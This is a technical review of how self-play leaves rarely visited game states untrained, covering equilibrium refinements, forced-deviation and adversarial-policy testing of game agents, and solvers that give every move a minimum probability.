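# Training with perturbations, diverse co-players and generated environments to cover rarely visited states

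## Why self-play leaves some states untrained

Self-play trains a game-playing program by having it play against copies or past versions of itself (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024, *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning*). Developers have used it to build strong programs for backgammon, Go, poker and the video games Dota 2 and StarCraft II. Pluribus, which beat elite professionals at six-player poker, started from random play and learned without records of human games (Brown and Sandholm, 2019).

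A program trained only by self-play practises mainly in the positions that its own play produces. When an opponent makes a move the program would never make, the game reaches positions where the program has had little or no practice, and it can play badly there even if it plays excellently everywhere else.

### Games, strategies and equilibria

Game theorists draw a game that unfolds over time as a tree. At each branching point, or node, either a player or chance makes a move, as when a dealer turns a card. Each branch is an available action, and each endpoint has a payoff for every player. In games with hidden information, a player often cannot tell which node it is at. The nodes it cannot tell apart form an information set, and it must act by the same rule at all of them. Garrido-Merchán (2026) uses Kuhn poker as an example in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*. In Kuhn poker,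 two players each get one card from a jack, a queen and a king. A player sees only its own card and the betting, so two nodes that differ only in the opponent's card belong to the same information set. Each player has six information sets.

A strategy, which machine-learning researchers call a policy, assigns a probability to every available action at every information set. It covers the whole game tree, including parts that following the strategy makes unreachable. A best response is a strategy that scores highest against given strategies of the other players. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, that are all best responses to each other, so no player gains by changing strategy alone.

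In a two-player zero-sum game, where one player wins exactly what the other loses, all equilibria give the same average result, called the value of the game. In Kuhn poker, the value is −1/18 of a chip per hand for the player who moves first. A strategy's exploitability is how much a best-responding opponent gains against it beyond the value. If such an opponent holds the first player to −0.10 chips per hand, the first player's strategy has an exploitability of about 0.04 chips per hand.

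### Where the training signal comes from

In reinforcement learning, an agent observes its situation, acts, and receives a new observation and a numerical reward. The total reward over a game is called the return. The learning rule makes actions more likely if they led to a higher return than the agent had learned to expect, and less likely if they led to a lower one. *Learning to Play* (2026) explains that in self-play the opponent is the environment, and since the opponent is the same program, the system generates its own training examples.

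This rule does not correct the agent's behaviour in situations that do not come up. If the policy is a table with one row per information set, the row for an unvisited set keeps its initial values. If the policy is a neural network, its output for that set changes, but only as a by-product of training on other situations. The output is often sensible, because similar positions tend to call for similar moves, but no game result has tested it.

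Poker programs partly avoid this problem. Pluribus learned by counterfactual regret minimisation, which reviews the decisions in a simulated hand and works out what the player's other actions would have earned. A player therefore learns about states that its own unusual moves would lead to, but much less about states that follow another player's unusual moves, because the procedure weights each information set by how often chance and the other players' actions lead to it.

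### A game with an untrained state

In a game with two decisions, player 1 first chooses either Stop, which gives both players 0, or Continue. After Continue, player 2 takes either 1 or 5 from player 1. Player 1 loses at least 1 by continuing, so Stop is best whatever player 2 would do, and the value of the game is 0.

Let q be the probability that player 2's policy takes 5, and e the probability that player 1 continues. Player 2's average payoff is then

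e × [(1 − q) × 1 + q × 5] = e(1 + 4q).

Player 2 earns 4e more by always taking 5 than by always taking 1. When e is 0, this advantage disappears, so every q is a best response to Stop and forms a Nash equilibrium with it. This includes strategies in which player 2 would take 1 and leave the other 4. The node after Continue is an off-path state, meaning that play never or almost never reaches it when all players follow their learned strategies.

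Training starts at about e = 0.5, because a random player 1 continues half the time. At first, player 2 therefore gets plenty of data, all of it favouring 5. But player 1 learns from the same games to stop. Once e has fallen to one in a thousand, a million games give player 2 only about a thousand decisions to learn from, and always choosing 5 over 1 is worth just 0.004 per game. At e = 0, player 2 gets no data. The final value of q depends on how fast each player learned.

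In a game this small player 2 would very likely learn to take 5 in time. A large game has vast numbers of such states, and many will see few visits, or none, before the mistakes that lead to them die out. Early lessons may not last either: *Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones* belongs to a line of work that treats forgetting as a familiar defect, and

 that 2026 paper describes how self-play agents overfit to a single opponent and forget how to win against past versions.

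### Missing a gain and being led into a loss

An agent can go wrong in two ways after a deviation, which is a move that the learned strategies would not make. It may fail to profit from another player's mistake, as player 2 does when it takes 1 instead of 5, though it still ends up better off than if player 1 had stopped. Or it may end up with less than if everybody had played as expected.

In a two-player zero-sum game, an agent that plays an exact equilibrium strategy risks only missing a gain. The opponent cannot gain by leaving the equilibrium, so the agent cannot lose by it. Brown and Sandholm note that the strategy therefore cannot lose on average, whatever the opponent does, provided that the rules favour neither side or the players take turns in each seat. This guarantees only a minimum average payoff, and the agent may still fail to profit from an opponent's mistakes. In *Smoothing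 Method for Approximate Extensive-Form Perfect Equilibrium*, Kroer, Farina and Sandholm (2017) describe a game nearly identical to the Stop/Continue game in which an equilibrium player forgoes a payoff of 5. They also point out that after an opponent's big mistake, an equilibrium strategy might give back everything the mistake was worth.

Training in large games yields approximate equilibria, which also risk losses. In a version of the example with one payoff changed, player 2 responds to Continue by either taking 5 from player 1, with probability q, or paying 5 to player 1. Continuing then earns player 1 an average of 5 − 10q, so Stop is best only while q is at least one half. Every exact equilibrium meets this condition, but self-play may not. Player 1 might learn to stop while player 2 is still taking 5 most of the time, and player 2's policy might then drift to q = 0.2 for lack of data.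 Player 1 would keep stopping, both would score 0 in every game, and nothing in the training record would look wrong. However, a new opponent who continued would win an average of 3 per game from player 2. Game theorists call this a self-confirming equilibrium, in which the players correctly predict everything they observe but may be wrong about the rest.

Low exploitability would rule out a large average loss to any opponent, but an agent's scores against copies of itself do not measure exploitability. Superhuman Go programs, for instance, lost to adversaries that researchers had trained against them. An agent with low exploitability can still play badly in rare states, because exploitability is an average over the whole game. If an opponent can force a 100-chip blunder in only one deal in 10,000, that blunder adds just 0.01 chips per deal to the agent's exploitability.

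Kroer and colleagues looked for such hidden weaknesses in an enlarged version of Leduc hold'em, a small poker game researchers use for tests. They measured how much a player could gain by switching to its best play at the worst information set, assuming the game had reached it. This gain was about a hundred times higher for two standard solvers than for a solver that had to give every action a minimum probability.

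### How much data on deviations an equilibrium requires

For a single agent in a fixed environment, a record of past play that covers the optimal policy can be enough to learn that policy. Cui and Du (2022), in *When is Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Game Solvable?*, proved that the corresponding statement for two players is false. Their counterexample needs only two actions each. The row player wants a high number and the column player a low one:

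| | b1 | b2 |
|---|---|---|
| a1 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| a2 | 0 or 1 | 0.75 |

If the uncertain entry is 0, the equilibrium is a1 against b1; if it is 1, the equilibrium is a2 against b2. A learner with unlimited data on the other three cells has data on both candidate equilibria, but the data fit both games equally well. Whatever strategies the learner chooses, in one of the two games the players could gain a total of at least 0.25 by switching to best responses.

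The record must also include what happens after every possible departure from the equilibrium by either player alone. Cui and Du proved that this condition is necessary and sufficient in their setting, and *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Offline Zero-Sum Markov Games* (2022) builds on it. Games with hidden information may require more, since *Offline Equilibrium Finding* (2022) proves that its own model-based algorithm can miss the equilibrium of a tree-form game even with such a record.

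These results concern fixed records, whereas self-play agents choose which games they generate. Once both agents stop experimenting, however, their recent games form a record of the narrow kind. Meeting the condition also guarantees only an equilibrium, not necessarily the best one. For the equilibrium of the original Stop/Continue game in which player 2 would take 1, a record that meets the condition must include Stop, and Continue followed by 1. It can omit Continue followed by 5, because both players have left the equilibrium at that point. Player 2 could learn from this record to play safely and still not know that 5 was available.

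### More players and mixed interests

With three or more players, the argument for the floor no longer holds, because a deviation that does not help the player who makes it can still move money between the other players. Even if each player uses a strategy from some equilibrium, their strategies may not form an equilibrium together. Brown and Sandholm illustrate this with the Lemonade Stand Game, in which each player picks a point on a ring and wants to be far from everyone else. Any even spacing is an equilibrium, so there are infinitely many, and players who each compute one separately are unlikely to end up evenly spaced.

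The same problem can arise between two players whose interests partly overlap. In the battle of the sexes, which Garrido-Merchán uses as an example, two people earn 2 and 1 if both go to the opera, 1 and 2 if both go to the football, and nothing if they go to different places. Going to the opera together is an exact equilibrium, but if the second person goes to the football instead, the first gets 0, which is less than the average of 2/3 they could have guaranteed by choosing the opera with probability 1/3. Self-play can still produce good strategies without a guarantee, as Pluribus's results in six-player poker show, but the evidence that they are good is then entirely empirical.

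### Equilibria that require sensible play off the path

Economists studied the problem of off-path states long before machine learning researchers did. They addressed it with equilibrium refinements, which are extra conditions that rule out equilibria with irrational play in those states.

A subgame is a part of the game tree that starts at a node the player to move can identify and splits no information set. A subgame perfect equilibrium is a set of strategies that form a Nash equilibrium in every subgame, including those that play never reaches. In the original example, player 2's decision after Continue starts a subgame, so player 2 must take 5 in a subgame perfect equilibrium.

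Games with hidden information have few proper subgames, so Selten (1975) proposed a stricter condition in *Reexamination of the Perfectness Concept for Equilibrium Points in Extensive Games*. Suppose every player must play each available action with at least some small probability, called a tremble, so that play can reach every part of the game. A trembling-hand perfect equilibrium is a limit of the equilibria of such games as the trembles shrink to zero. With trembles, e is always positive in the example, so taking 5 is always better by 4e, and only q = 1 remains.

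Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Sequential Equilibria*, pair strategies with beliefs, which are the probabilities a player assigns at each information set to the nodes it could be at. In a sequential equilibrium, every decision is optimal for the rest of the game given those beliefs. Bayes' rule determines the beliefs at information sets that the strategies can reach. At other information sets, the beliefs must be limits of those that players would hold if they sometimes made mistakes, as the probability of mistakes goes to zero. Konicki, Chakraborty and Wellman (2026), in *Computing Perfect Bayesian Equilibria, with Application to Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis*, find this limit requirement unintuitive and hard to verify, and compute a weaker refinement instead.

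All three concepts treat a mistake as a slip by a player who will play well from then on. They do not require an agent to infer from one bad move that the opponent is weak and will make more, so even a refined strategy may win less than it could against a consistently poor player.

### Where a trainer can intervene

A trainer can supply the missing data by changing the actions, the starting state, the co-players (the other agents in the game) or the environment. In the Stop/Continue game, the trainer can change the actions by occasionally forcing player 1 to continue, though this means playing some deliberately bad moves. Starting games at player 2's decision is more direct and trains player 2 every time, but somebody has to know which states need attention. The trainer can also pair player 2 with a co-player that does continue, such as an old version of player 1 or a specially trained opponent.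 Player 2 then learns about the deviations these co-players happen to make. Finally, the trainer can change the environment, for instance by generating versions of the game in which continuing is sometimes the better move, so that a competent player 1 chooses it. What player 2 learns in these versions helps only if it carries over to the original game.

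## How to test play after a deviation

To find out whether an agent needs any of these interventions, or whether one has worked, a tester has to bring about the states that self-play rarely reaches. Trainers should plan the tests before training begins, since some of them need things that are hard to get afterwards: saved copies of the agent from every stage of training, and opponents, partners and levels that the agent has never trained on. (A level is one concrete environment, produced by setting the free parameters of an environment generator.)

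### Forcing a deviation and handing over

The simplest test forces a deviation, hands control to the agent and measures how well it does from there. *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Witty, Lee and colleagues, 2018) describes three ways to do this with a single agent. The tester can make the agent take k random actions, start it from a position a human player reached, or start it partway through another agent's game. Witty, Lee and colleagues also edited positions directly. In Amidar, a video game similar to Pac-Man in which the player earns points by tracing the lines of a grid, they filled in one line segment in advance. This left the level no further from completion, yet a trained agent scored roughly a tenth as much.

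In a game with several players, the tester can force anybody's move. Let s be the state after the deviation, π the agent's policy, and σ the policies that the other players follow from s onwards. The agent's score is the gap

D(s, σ) = max over π′ of V(s; π′, σ) − V(s; π, σ),

where V is the agent's average return from s. A gap of 0 means that no policy would have done better. In the Stop/Continue game, a player 2 that always takes 1 after a forced Continue has a gap of 5 − 1 = 4.

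This test detects both losses and missed gains. To tell them apart after another player's deviation, the tester compares V(s; π, σ) with what the agent would have earned without the deviation. If the agent still earns at least that much, the gap is a missed gain. If the tester forced a bad move on the agent, this comparison includes the harm from that move, and only the gap reflects the agent's own play.

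The gap also depends on σ, which is what the tester assumes about later play. Suppose that after Continue, player 2 can either take 1 and end the game or press on. If player 2 presses on, player 1 chooses between losing 5 and winning 5. If player 1 would choose correctly, player 2 would lose 5 by pressing on, so taking 1 has a gap of 0. If player 1 would always blunder again, player 2 would win 5 by pressing on, so taking 1 has a gap of 4. Pressing on becomes the better choice once the chance of a second blunder exceeds 60%.

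A tester therefore has to report σ along with the gap. If σ is the other players' learned policies, the test treats the deviation as a single slip, much as the equilibrium refinements do. An opponent that responds optimally to the agent measures the payoff the agent is guaranteed from s, and a persistently weak opponent measures how well the agent exploits repeated mistakes. In games with hidden information, such as poker, the tester also has to choose which hands a player holds when the move is forced. A raise forced at random is equally likely with every hand, whereas a real player who makes that raise might mostly hold strong hands, so the best reply could differ.

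In large games nobody knows the best attainable return, so Witty and colleagues trained separate benchmark agents on each test condition and used their scores instead. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) propose calling a system human-robust if there is no point at which a person of ordinary skill could take over and consistently, and on purpose, get a substantially better result.

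Another option is to test only situations where the right move is obvious. *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents* (Knott, Carroll and colleagues, 2021) does this in Overcooked, a game in which two cooks prepare and serve soup together. In some tests the agent starts out holding a useless object, or there are an unlikely number of objects on the counters. In others its partner stands still or moves at random. Each situation is repeated with slightly different positions, because a learned policy can change its behaviour in response to irrelevant details. A hand-designed planning agent passed 86% of the odd-state tests and 95% of the odd-partner tests that required no memory. None of the agents trained by deep reinforcement learning scored above 65% on the suite.

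Testing with random deviations can badly understate the worst case. Kujur (2026), in *When Actions Disappear*, removed legal actions from poker agents, either at random or as chosen by a learned adversary. Across four sizes of Leduc hold'em, the adversary's removals did 2.2 to 4.8 times as much damage as random ones. In the smallest version, the ratio was still about 2.2 when both methods affected the same number of information sets, so the adversary did more damage because of which sets it chose. Removing an action is not the same as forcing a deviation, but a tester who samples deviations at random can miss the most damaging ones in the same way.

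### Exploitability, exact and approximate

A forced deviation covers only the states that the tester thought of or happened to sample. Exploitability takes in every state that an opponent could profit from reaching. In a small game, a program can compute it exactly by holding the agent's strategy fixed, going through the whole game tree and picking the opponent's best action at each information set. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, use a formula that does not require the value of the game. For a pair of strategies π₁ and π₂,

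exploitability = ½ × [v₁(b₁, π₂) + v₂(π₁, b₂)],

where b₁ is player 1's best response to π₂, b₂ is player 2's best response to π₁, and v₁ and v₂ are the players' average payoffs. The first term is the value of the game plus whatever π₂ gives away. The second is minus the value plus whatever π₁ gives away. The value cancels, which leaves the average exploitability of the two strategies.

Exploitability measures losses and ignores missed gains, as the two versions of the Stop/Continue game show:

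| Player 2's policy | Gap after a forced Continue | Player 2's exploitability |
|---|---|---|
| Original game: always takes 1 instead of 5 | 4 | 0 |
| Changed game: takes 5 one time in five, otherwise pays 5 | 8 | 3 |

In the original game a best-responding player 1 stops, so the exploitability of 0 hides player 2's poor choice.

Computing an exact best response is barely feasible for two-player limit hold'em, which has about 10¹⁴ decision points, and infeasible for the no-limit game, which has about 10¹⁶⁰. Timbers and colleagues replace the exact best response with a learned one. Once the agent's policy is fixed, it is part of the environment, so finding a best response becomes an ordinary single-agent learning problem. Their learner combines a neural network with tree search and uses the agent's policy to work out how likely each hidden hand is.

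A learned opponent cannot win more than the true best response, so its winnings give a lower bound on exploitability. In Leduc hold'em and Liar's Dice, where exploitability can be computed exactly, a neural-network opponent recovered between 86% and 97% of it. In a simplified no-limit hold'em, the learned opponent recovered 99% against an agent that acts at random but only 69% against one that always calls. An older method called local best response, which searches a short way ahead and relies on a hand-written poker rule, recovered 65% against the random agent and 99% against the one that always calls. It makes sense to run more than one method and keep the highest figure. There is no reason to approximate where exact computation is possible, since in Leduc hold'em it took 30 microseconds, against 150 seconds for the learned version.

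A search that finds no exploit is weak evidence that none exists. Timbers and colleagues also attacked their own version of AlphaZero, an agent that learns board games by self-play. In chess, their learner beat a copy from early in the agent's training but failed against all later copies. They believe the learner never won a game against those copies and so had nothing to learn from. The later agent was far from unbeatable, since even with search it could not beat the standard chess program Stockfish above level 5.

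In games that end in a win or a loss, exploitability is also too coarse. A strong chess program with one losing line and a program that always resigns are both maximally exploitable. Timbers and colleagues suggest measuring how much training it takes to find the exploit.

### Victim-play and the cost of an attack

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) call their form of this attack victim-play. An adversary plays full games against the agent under test, called the victim, whose policy stays frozen. The adversary learns only from its own moves because it has to beat the victim rather than imitate it.

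The adversary's access to the victim varies between studies. In *Adversarial Policies* (2019), Gleave, Dennis and colleagues gave the adversary black-box access, so it could play against the victim but not look inside it. Wang and colleagues gave theirs gray-box access, so it could run the victim's network on any position but not read the weights. Its tree search used the victim's network to predict the victim's replies.

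A new adversary loses almost every game against a strong victim, a problem Timbers and colleagues had in chess. Wang and colleagues avoid it with a curriculum in which the adversary first plays early checkpoints of the victim that do no search, then moves on to a stronger version whenever its win rate passes a threshold.

A high win rate does not by itself show a weakness, because a tester with enough computing power could train a better player. Wang and colleagues therefore also record the compute spent on training, and their adversaries beat a superhuman Go program with less than 14% of the compute used to train it. They also check whether the adversary loses to ordinary players that the Go program beats. If it does, it must be exploiting something specific to that program.

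Tseng and colleagues define training-compute robustness as the least compute needed to train an adversary that beats the victim at a chosen rate while using no more compute per move than the victim. A successful attack gives an upper bound on this number, but a failed attack does not give a lower bound, because a better training method might have succeeded. For a win rate of 50%, the upper bound is at most the compute used to train the victim, because repeating that training produces an evenly matched opponent.

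The early demonstration by Gleave and colleagues used simulated humanoid robots. The victims had trained against past versions of their opponents for at least 680 million timesteps, while the adversaries trained for 20 million, less than 3% as long. In one game, a runner has to get past a blocker. A normal blocker won 47% of games, while the adversary won 86% without standing up. It lay on the ground in contorted positions, and the runner fell over. When Gleave and colleagues hid the blocker's position from the runner, the runner beat the same adversary 99% of the time, so the adversary had been winning by affecting what the runner saw rather than by physically blocking it.

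Blockers that moved at random, or not at all, won less than 1% of games against the same runner. A tester who tried only these blockers would have concluded that the runner copes well with strange opponents. The attack did not work everywhere. In a sumo game where a player who falls over loses, the adversaries did worse than normal opponents against two of the three humanoid victims.

Victim-play detects losses but not missed gains. The adversary is rewarded for winning, not for making mistakes that the victim fails to punish. In the original Stop/Continue game, it would learn to stop. The method also works less well in cooperative games. Knott and colleagues point out that a hostile partner in Overcooked could stand at the serving counter and keep any agent's score at zero.

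### Searching for bad starting situations

A tester can also search over starting situations without training an adversary. *Multi-Agent Diagnostics for Robustness via Illuminated Diversity* (Samvelyan, Paglieri and colleagues, 2024) introduces a method for this called MADRID and applies it to TiZero, a program that learned 11-a-side simulated football in 45 days of training on a large cluster.

In this case a level consists of the starting positions of the ball and 20 players. MADRID scores each level by regret, which in environment design is the gap between the best possible return on a level and the agent's return. Since nobody knows the best possible return, MADRID estimates regret with a reference policy:

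estimated regret = V(reference, agent) − V(agent, agent).

The first term is the reference policy's average result against the agent under test, and the second is the average result of a copy of the agent against it. A goal against the agent under test counts as 1, and a goal by it counts as −1. A reference policy can be weaker than the agent overall, as long as it does better on some levels. Samvelyan and colleagues used 48 checkpoints from TiZero's training and three simple built-in bots as reference policies.

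The search divides the pitch into 160 cells and keeps an archive with one slot for each combination of reference policy and ball position. It starts from random levels. At each step it picks a stored level, shifts the ball and players by random amounts, and estimates the new level's regret over four short games. The new level goes into the slot for its ball position if that slot is empty or holds a level with lower regret. This fills the archive with different kinds of bad situations, whereas a plain search for the highest regret might return many versions of one. A run of 5,000 steps took about eight and a half days on one graphics processor.

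On about 90% of the levels that MADRID found, a nominally weaker reference policy outperformed TiZero, and on about 70% it scored within the 128-step test. TiZero passed to players who were clearly offside, shot into its own goal, and failed to tackle slow-running opponents. On random levels the average estimated regret was slightly below zero, so random sampling would probably have missed these failures.

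The figures of 90% and 70% apply only to levels that the search selected because TiZero did badly on them, and some of those levels may never come up in a real match. The search also keeps the highest of many noisy regret estimates, which overstates regret, so a tester should replay the final levels in fresh games. But MADRID does detect both losses, such as TiZero's own goals, and missed gains, such as the chances it wasted in front of goal. For later play, MADRID assumes that the opposing team plays like TiZero.

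### Held-out co-players and levels

Only the last test must be ready before training, because a co-player or level used in training is no longer a fair test. Samvelyan (2024), in *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*, trained agents on generated levels, then tested them on human-designed laser-tag arenas, on Formula 1 tracks, and against agents trained by other methods. The usual test for cooperative agents is cross-play, which pairs agents from separate training runs. *Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion* (2026) pairs 60 agents this way.

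With strong co-players, this test mostly detects losses. To detect missed gains, the tester can use weak co-players, which make mistakes the agent should punish, and compare the agent's winnings with those of an agent trained specifically against them.

Testers should report the worst result alongside the average. An agent that scores 95% with 19 partners and 0% with the twentieth averages about 90%, the same as an agent that scores 90% with everyone. The lowest of many results is partly bad luck, so testers should run new games with the worst pairings before reporting them.

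### Errors that make an agent look better than it is

The most common error is to test an agent on the attacks it trained against. Gleave and colleagues continued training their runner against the adversary that had beaten it, and the adversary's win rate fell from 87% to about 10%. They then trained a new adversary against the improved runner, and it won at least as often as the first had originally. Tseng and colleagues found the same pattern in Go. Researchers can tell whether a defence works in general only by testing the final agent against an adversary trained from scratch, or at least retrained, against it.

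Another error is to stop training the adversary too early. Some of the Go programs that Tseng and colleagues trained looked robust only because the adversaries assigned to them had stopped improving. A tester should train several adversaries from different starting points, let them run until their win rates level off, and publish the compute used along with the result. If all of them fail, the tester can check that the attack works at all by running it on an agent with a known weakness. Weak adversaries also do harm during training. *Keep on Going* (2025), a paper on humanoid robots, describes how an attacker can stop improving and leave the robot's policy overfitted to it.

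Averages and small samples both hide rare failures. If an agent fails in one game in 10,000, a tester who plays 1,000 games has about a 10% chance of seeing a failure. A 95% chance takes about 30,000 games, but far fewer if the games start at the suspect states. Knott and colleagues found that their tests revealed differences between agents that average reward generally did not. They also found that training from more varied states improved the test scores but lowered average reward, so a trainer who looked only at the average would have rejected the more robust agent.

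## Solving games in which every move has a minimum probability

The most literal way to use trembles is to make the game's rules require a minimum probability for every action. A solver finds an equilibrium of this perturbed game, then repeats the process with smaller and smaller minimums. The strategies it approaches form Selten's trembling-hand perfect equilibrium. For game trees, this is usually called extensive-form perfect equilibrium, to distinguish it from variants with other kinds of trembles.

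In the Stop/Continue game, when every move must have a probability of at least 0.01, player 2 takes 5 with probability 0.99, the highest allowed. Lowering the minimum to 0.001 raises this to 0.999.

### Counterfactual regret minimisation

Counterfactual regret minimisation, the method behind Pluribus, builds on a rule called regret matching. An action's regret is how much more it would have earned than the strategy the player used. (In environment design, regret instead compares returns on a level.) The player keeps a running total of each action's regret, and in the next round chooses among the actions with positive totals, with probabilities proportional to those totals. Totals of 6, 2 and −3 give probabilities of 75%, 25% and 0%. If no total is positive, the player can use any strategy, and most programs choose at random.

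When both players in a zero-sum game follow this rule for T rounds, their average regret shrinks at least as fast as 1/√T, and their average strategies approach an equilibrium.

A game tree has too many complete plans for a program to keep a regret total for each one, so counterfactual regret minimisation keeps separate totals at each information set. In every iteration, it goes through the tree and works out what each action would have earned from that point on. It then multiplies the regrets by the probability that chance and the opponent lead to that point, leaving out the player's own earlier choices. A faster variant, CFR+, resets negative totals to zero after each iteration.

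The multiplication does not harm the overall result, since a mistake loses no chips at an information set that the opponent never lets the game reach. But every regret there is zero, so the totals stop changing and the strategy stays wherever the early iterations left it. A low probability of reaching the information set is nearly as bad. Suppose action a builds up a lead of 10 in total regret over action b while the opponent is still playing almost at random, and later changes elsewhere in the tree make b better by one chip. If the opponent now reaches this information set once in 10,000 games, each iteration cuts the lead by 0.0001, and b needs 100,000 iterations to catch up. If a tremble keeps the probability at 0.01, b needs 1,000.

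Averaging causes a similar problem after the player's own deviations. The average strategy at an information set weights each iteration by the probability that the player's own earlier moves led there. If the player gave up a line of play in the early iterations, the average strategy for that line comes mostly from those iterations, when the player still played it poorly.

### Running it with a minimum probability

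Ordinary regret matching gives probability 0 to any action without a positive total, which a perturbed game forbids. Farina, Kroer and Sandholm (2017), in *Regret Minimization in Behaviorally-Constrained Zero-Sum Games*, solved this with a change of basis. With three actions and a minimum of 0.05, the permitted strategies form a triangle with these corners:

(0.90, 0.05, 0.05), (0.05, 0.90, 0.05), (0.05, 0.05, 0.90).

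Every permitted strategy is a weighted average of the corners. The program therefore runs regret matching on the corners, as though they were the actions, and converts the resulting weights into probabilities:

probability of an action = 0.05 + 0.85 × weight of its corner.

The factor 0.85 is the probability left after each of the three moves gets its minimum of 0.05. In effect, the player chooses freely 85% of the time and moves uniformly at random the other 15%.

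The regrets must also refer to corners. A corner earns 0.85 times the payoff of its main action, plus 0.05 times the sum of all three payoffs. Here is one iteration of the CFR+ version, with starting totals of 6, 2 and 0 and action payoffs of 4, 8 and 0:

| | Action A | Action B | Action C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of corner | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Probability of action | 0.6875 | 0.2625 | 0.05 |
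| Payoff of action | 4 | 8 | 0 |
| Payoff of corner | 4.0 | 7.4 | 0.6 |
| Regret of corner | −0.85 | 2.55 | −4.25 |
| New total | 5.15 | 4.55 | 0 |
| Next probability of action | 0.501 | 0.449 | 0.05 |

The player's strategy earns 0.6875 × 4 + 0.2625 × 8 = 4.85, and each corner's regret is its payoff minus 4.85. Action C keeps a 5% probability however low its payoff.

The conversion adds almost no work, and Farina and colleagues proved that the method has the same worst-case speed in the perturbed game as the original method has in the ordinary game. They also allow a different minimum for every action at every information set. A trainer with records of real opponents could therefore make common mistakes more likely than rare ones by setting higher minimums for them.

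### What a minimum probability gains and costs

Farina and colleagues tested the method on Leduc hold'em with three and with five card ranks. They compared it with two standard solvers, CFR+ and the excessive gap technique, run without a minimum move probability. For each solver, they recorded the largest regret at any information set, assuming the game had reached it. With five ranks, both standard solvers had about a hundred times as much regret as the perturbed method. With three ranks, the excessive gap technique did as badly as before, and CFR+ still had more than ten times as much regret as the perturbed method.

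The gain depended on the minimum probability. Of the five values tested, 0.005 and 0.01 worked best. At 0.001, rarely reached information sets took a long time to improve. At 0.05 and 0.1 they improved quickly, but the regret then stayed fairly high because the forced mistakes lose chips. If one action loses 20 chips more than the best one, playing it with probability 0.05 loses an average of one chip each time the decision comes up.

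The minimum also limits how close the strategy can get to an equilibrium of the original game. In these tests, exploitability fell about as fast as with ordinary CFR+, then stopped falling once the solver had nearly solved the perturbed game. A trainer who stops before that point gets the better off-path play with almost no increase in exploitability. After that point, the trainer has to trade lower exploitability against better play in rare states.

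Kroer and colleagues obtained the hundredfold gain described earlier by adding a minimum probability for each move to the excessive gap technique. An exact best response can jump from one action to another after a tiny change in the opponent's strategy. The excessive gap technique smooths out these jumps by penalising lopsided strategies, and weakens the penalty as the two players' strategies improve. To make it work in a perturbed game, they calculate the penalty from the corner weights, which they find by reversing the conversion. For example, a probability of 0.6875 becomes a weight of (0.6875 − 0.05) / 0.85 = 0.75.

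In theory, this method needs ten times as many iterations for ten times the accuracy, whereas the guarantee for regret matching requires a hundred times as many. In Leduc, it showed the same pattern as the perturbed CFR+, with the same best range of 0.005 to 0.01. Since two quite different solvers gained about the same amount, the gain probably comes from the minimum probability rather than the solver.

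### Shrinking the minimum during the run

Both 2017 methods keep the minimum probability fixed, so they are not guaranteed to reach an exact extensive-form perfect equilibrium, as *Last-iterate Convergence to Trembling-hand Perfect Equilibria* (2022) points out. Farina and colleagues had considered lowering the minimum during the run but left open how fast to lower it. Lowering it too fast leaves too little time to improve play in rare states, while lowering it too slowly prolongs the forced mistakes that limit the strategy.

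*Last-Iterate Convergence in Adaptive Regret Minimization for Approximate Extensive-Form Perfect Equilibrium* (Ren, Sun and colleagues, 2025) lowers the minimum probability according to the solver's progress. The program measures the largest regret at any information set, again assuming that the game has reached it. When this regret falls below a threshold, the program multiplies both the minimum and the threshold by a fixed factor. In five-rank Leduc, the minimum started at 0.1, the threshold at 0.5 and the factor was one half. Seven halvings bring the minimum below 0.001 and the threshold to about 0.004.

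Ren and colleagues' method also removes the need for averaging. In ordinary regret matching, the current strategy can keep circling the equilibrium, and only the average converges. Their method adds a small term to each action's value that pulls the strategy towards a reference strategy. After a set number of iterations, the current strategy becomes the new reference. They proved that for a fixed minimum probability, the current strategy itself approaches an equilibrium of the perturbed game, a property called last-iterate convergence. The proof, however, requires each reference to stay in place for an unlimited number of iterations. Last-iterate convergence would be useful with neural networks, because averaging the strategies of many past networks takes a lot of computing resources, but the experiments used only tables.

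Ren and colleagues tested their method on seven versions of Kuhn poker, Leduc, Liar's Dice and Goofspiel, the largest with about 35,000 information sets. With a fixed minimum probability, the method showed the familiar trade-off. At 0.1, regret at rare information sets fell quickly but exploitability stayed high, and at 0.001, regret in the smaller Goofspiel did not fall. The version with a shrinking minimum did well on both measures in every game, and in the larger Liar's Dice it brought the worst regret below 10⁻¹⁰.

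The comparison with older methods is less convincing. Ren and colleagues tuned their own settings for each game, but ran the older fixed-minimum methods only at 0.001, the value that was too slow in 2017. A fairer test would have included 0.01. They did include one earlier method that also adjusts its trembles, and their method beat it.

### Whose future mistakes a player should allow for

In a perturbed game, a player has to account for its own later mistakes as well as other players'. Ganzfried (2026), in *Polynomial-Time Computation of Extensive-Form Proper Equilibria in Two-Player Zero-Sum Games*, illustrates this with a small game tree. Player 1 either chooses Out and receives 1, or chooses In and moves again. At the second move, G gives 1 and B gives 0. A player who never makes mistakes can earn 1 either way. But if player 1 plays B by mistake with probability ε, In is worth only 1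 − ε, so Out is the only choice in an extensive-form perfect equilibrium.

In a quasi-perfect equilibrium, which the economist Eric van Damme introduced in 1984, a player allows for future mistakes by others but not for its own. In and Out are then equally good. A small addition to Ganzfried's tree makes the two concepts disagree outright. Suppose that after In and G, player 2 has to pay either 1 or 2, and pays 2 only by mistake. If every mistake has probability ε:

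| | Value of Out | Value of In | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 allows for its own mistakes | 1 | (1 − ε)(1 + ε) = 1 − ε² | Out |
| Player 1 allows only for player 2's mistakes | 1 | 1 + ε | In |

These choices remain the same however small ε becomes. Out is a poor choice for a reliable player because In followed by G never earns less and sometimes earns more, which makes Out weakly dominated. Blume and Meier (2019), in *Perfect Quasi-Perfect Equilibrium*, note that extensive-form perfection can allow weakly dominated strategies and that quasi-perfection avoids them. Hansen and Lund (2021), in *Computational Complexity of Computing a Quasi-Proper Equilibrium*, mention a two-player voting game in which every extensive-form perfect equilibrium uses weakly dominated strategies.

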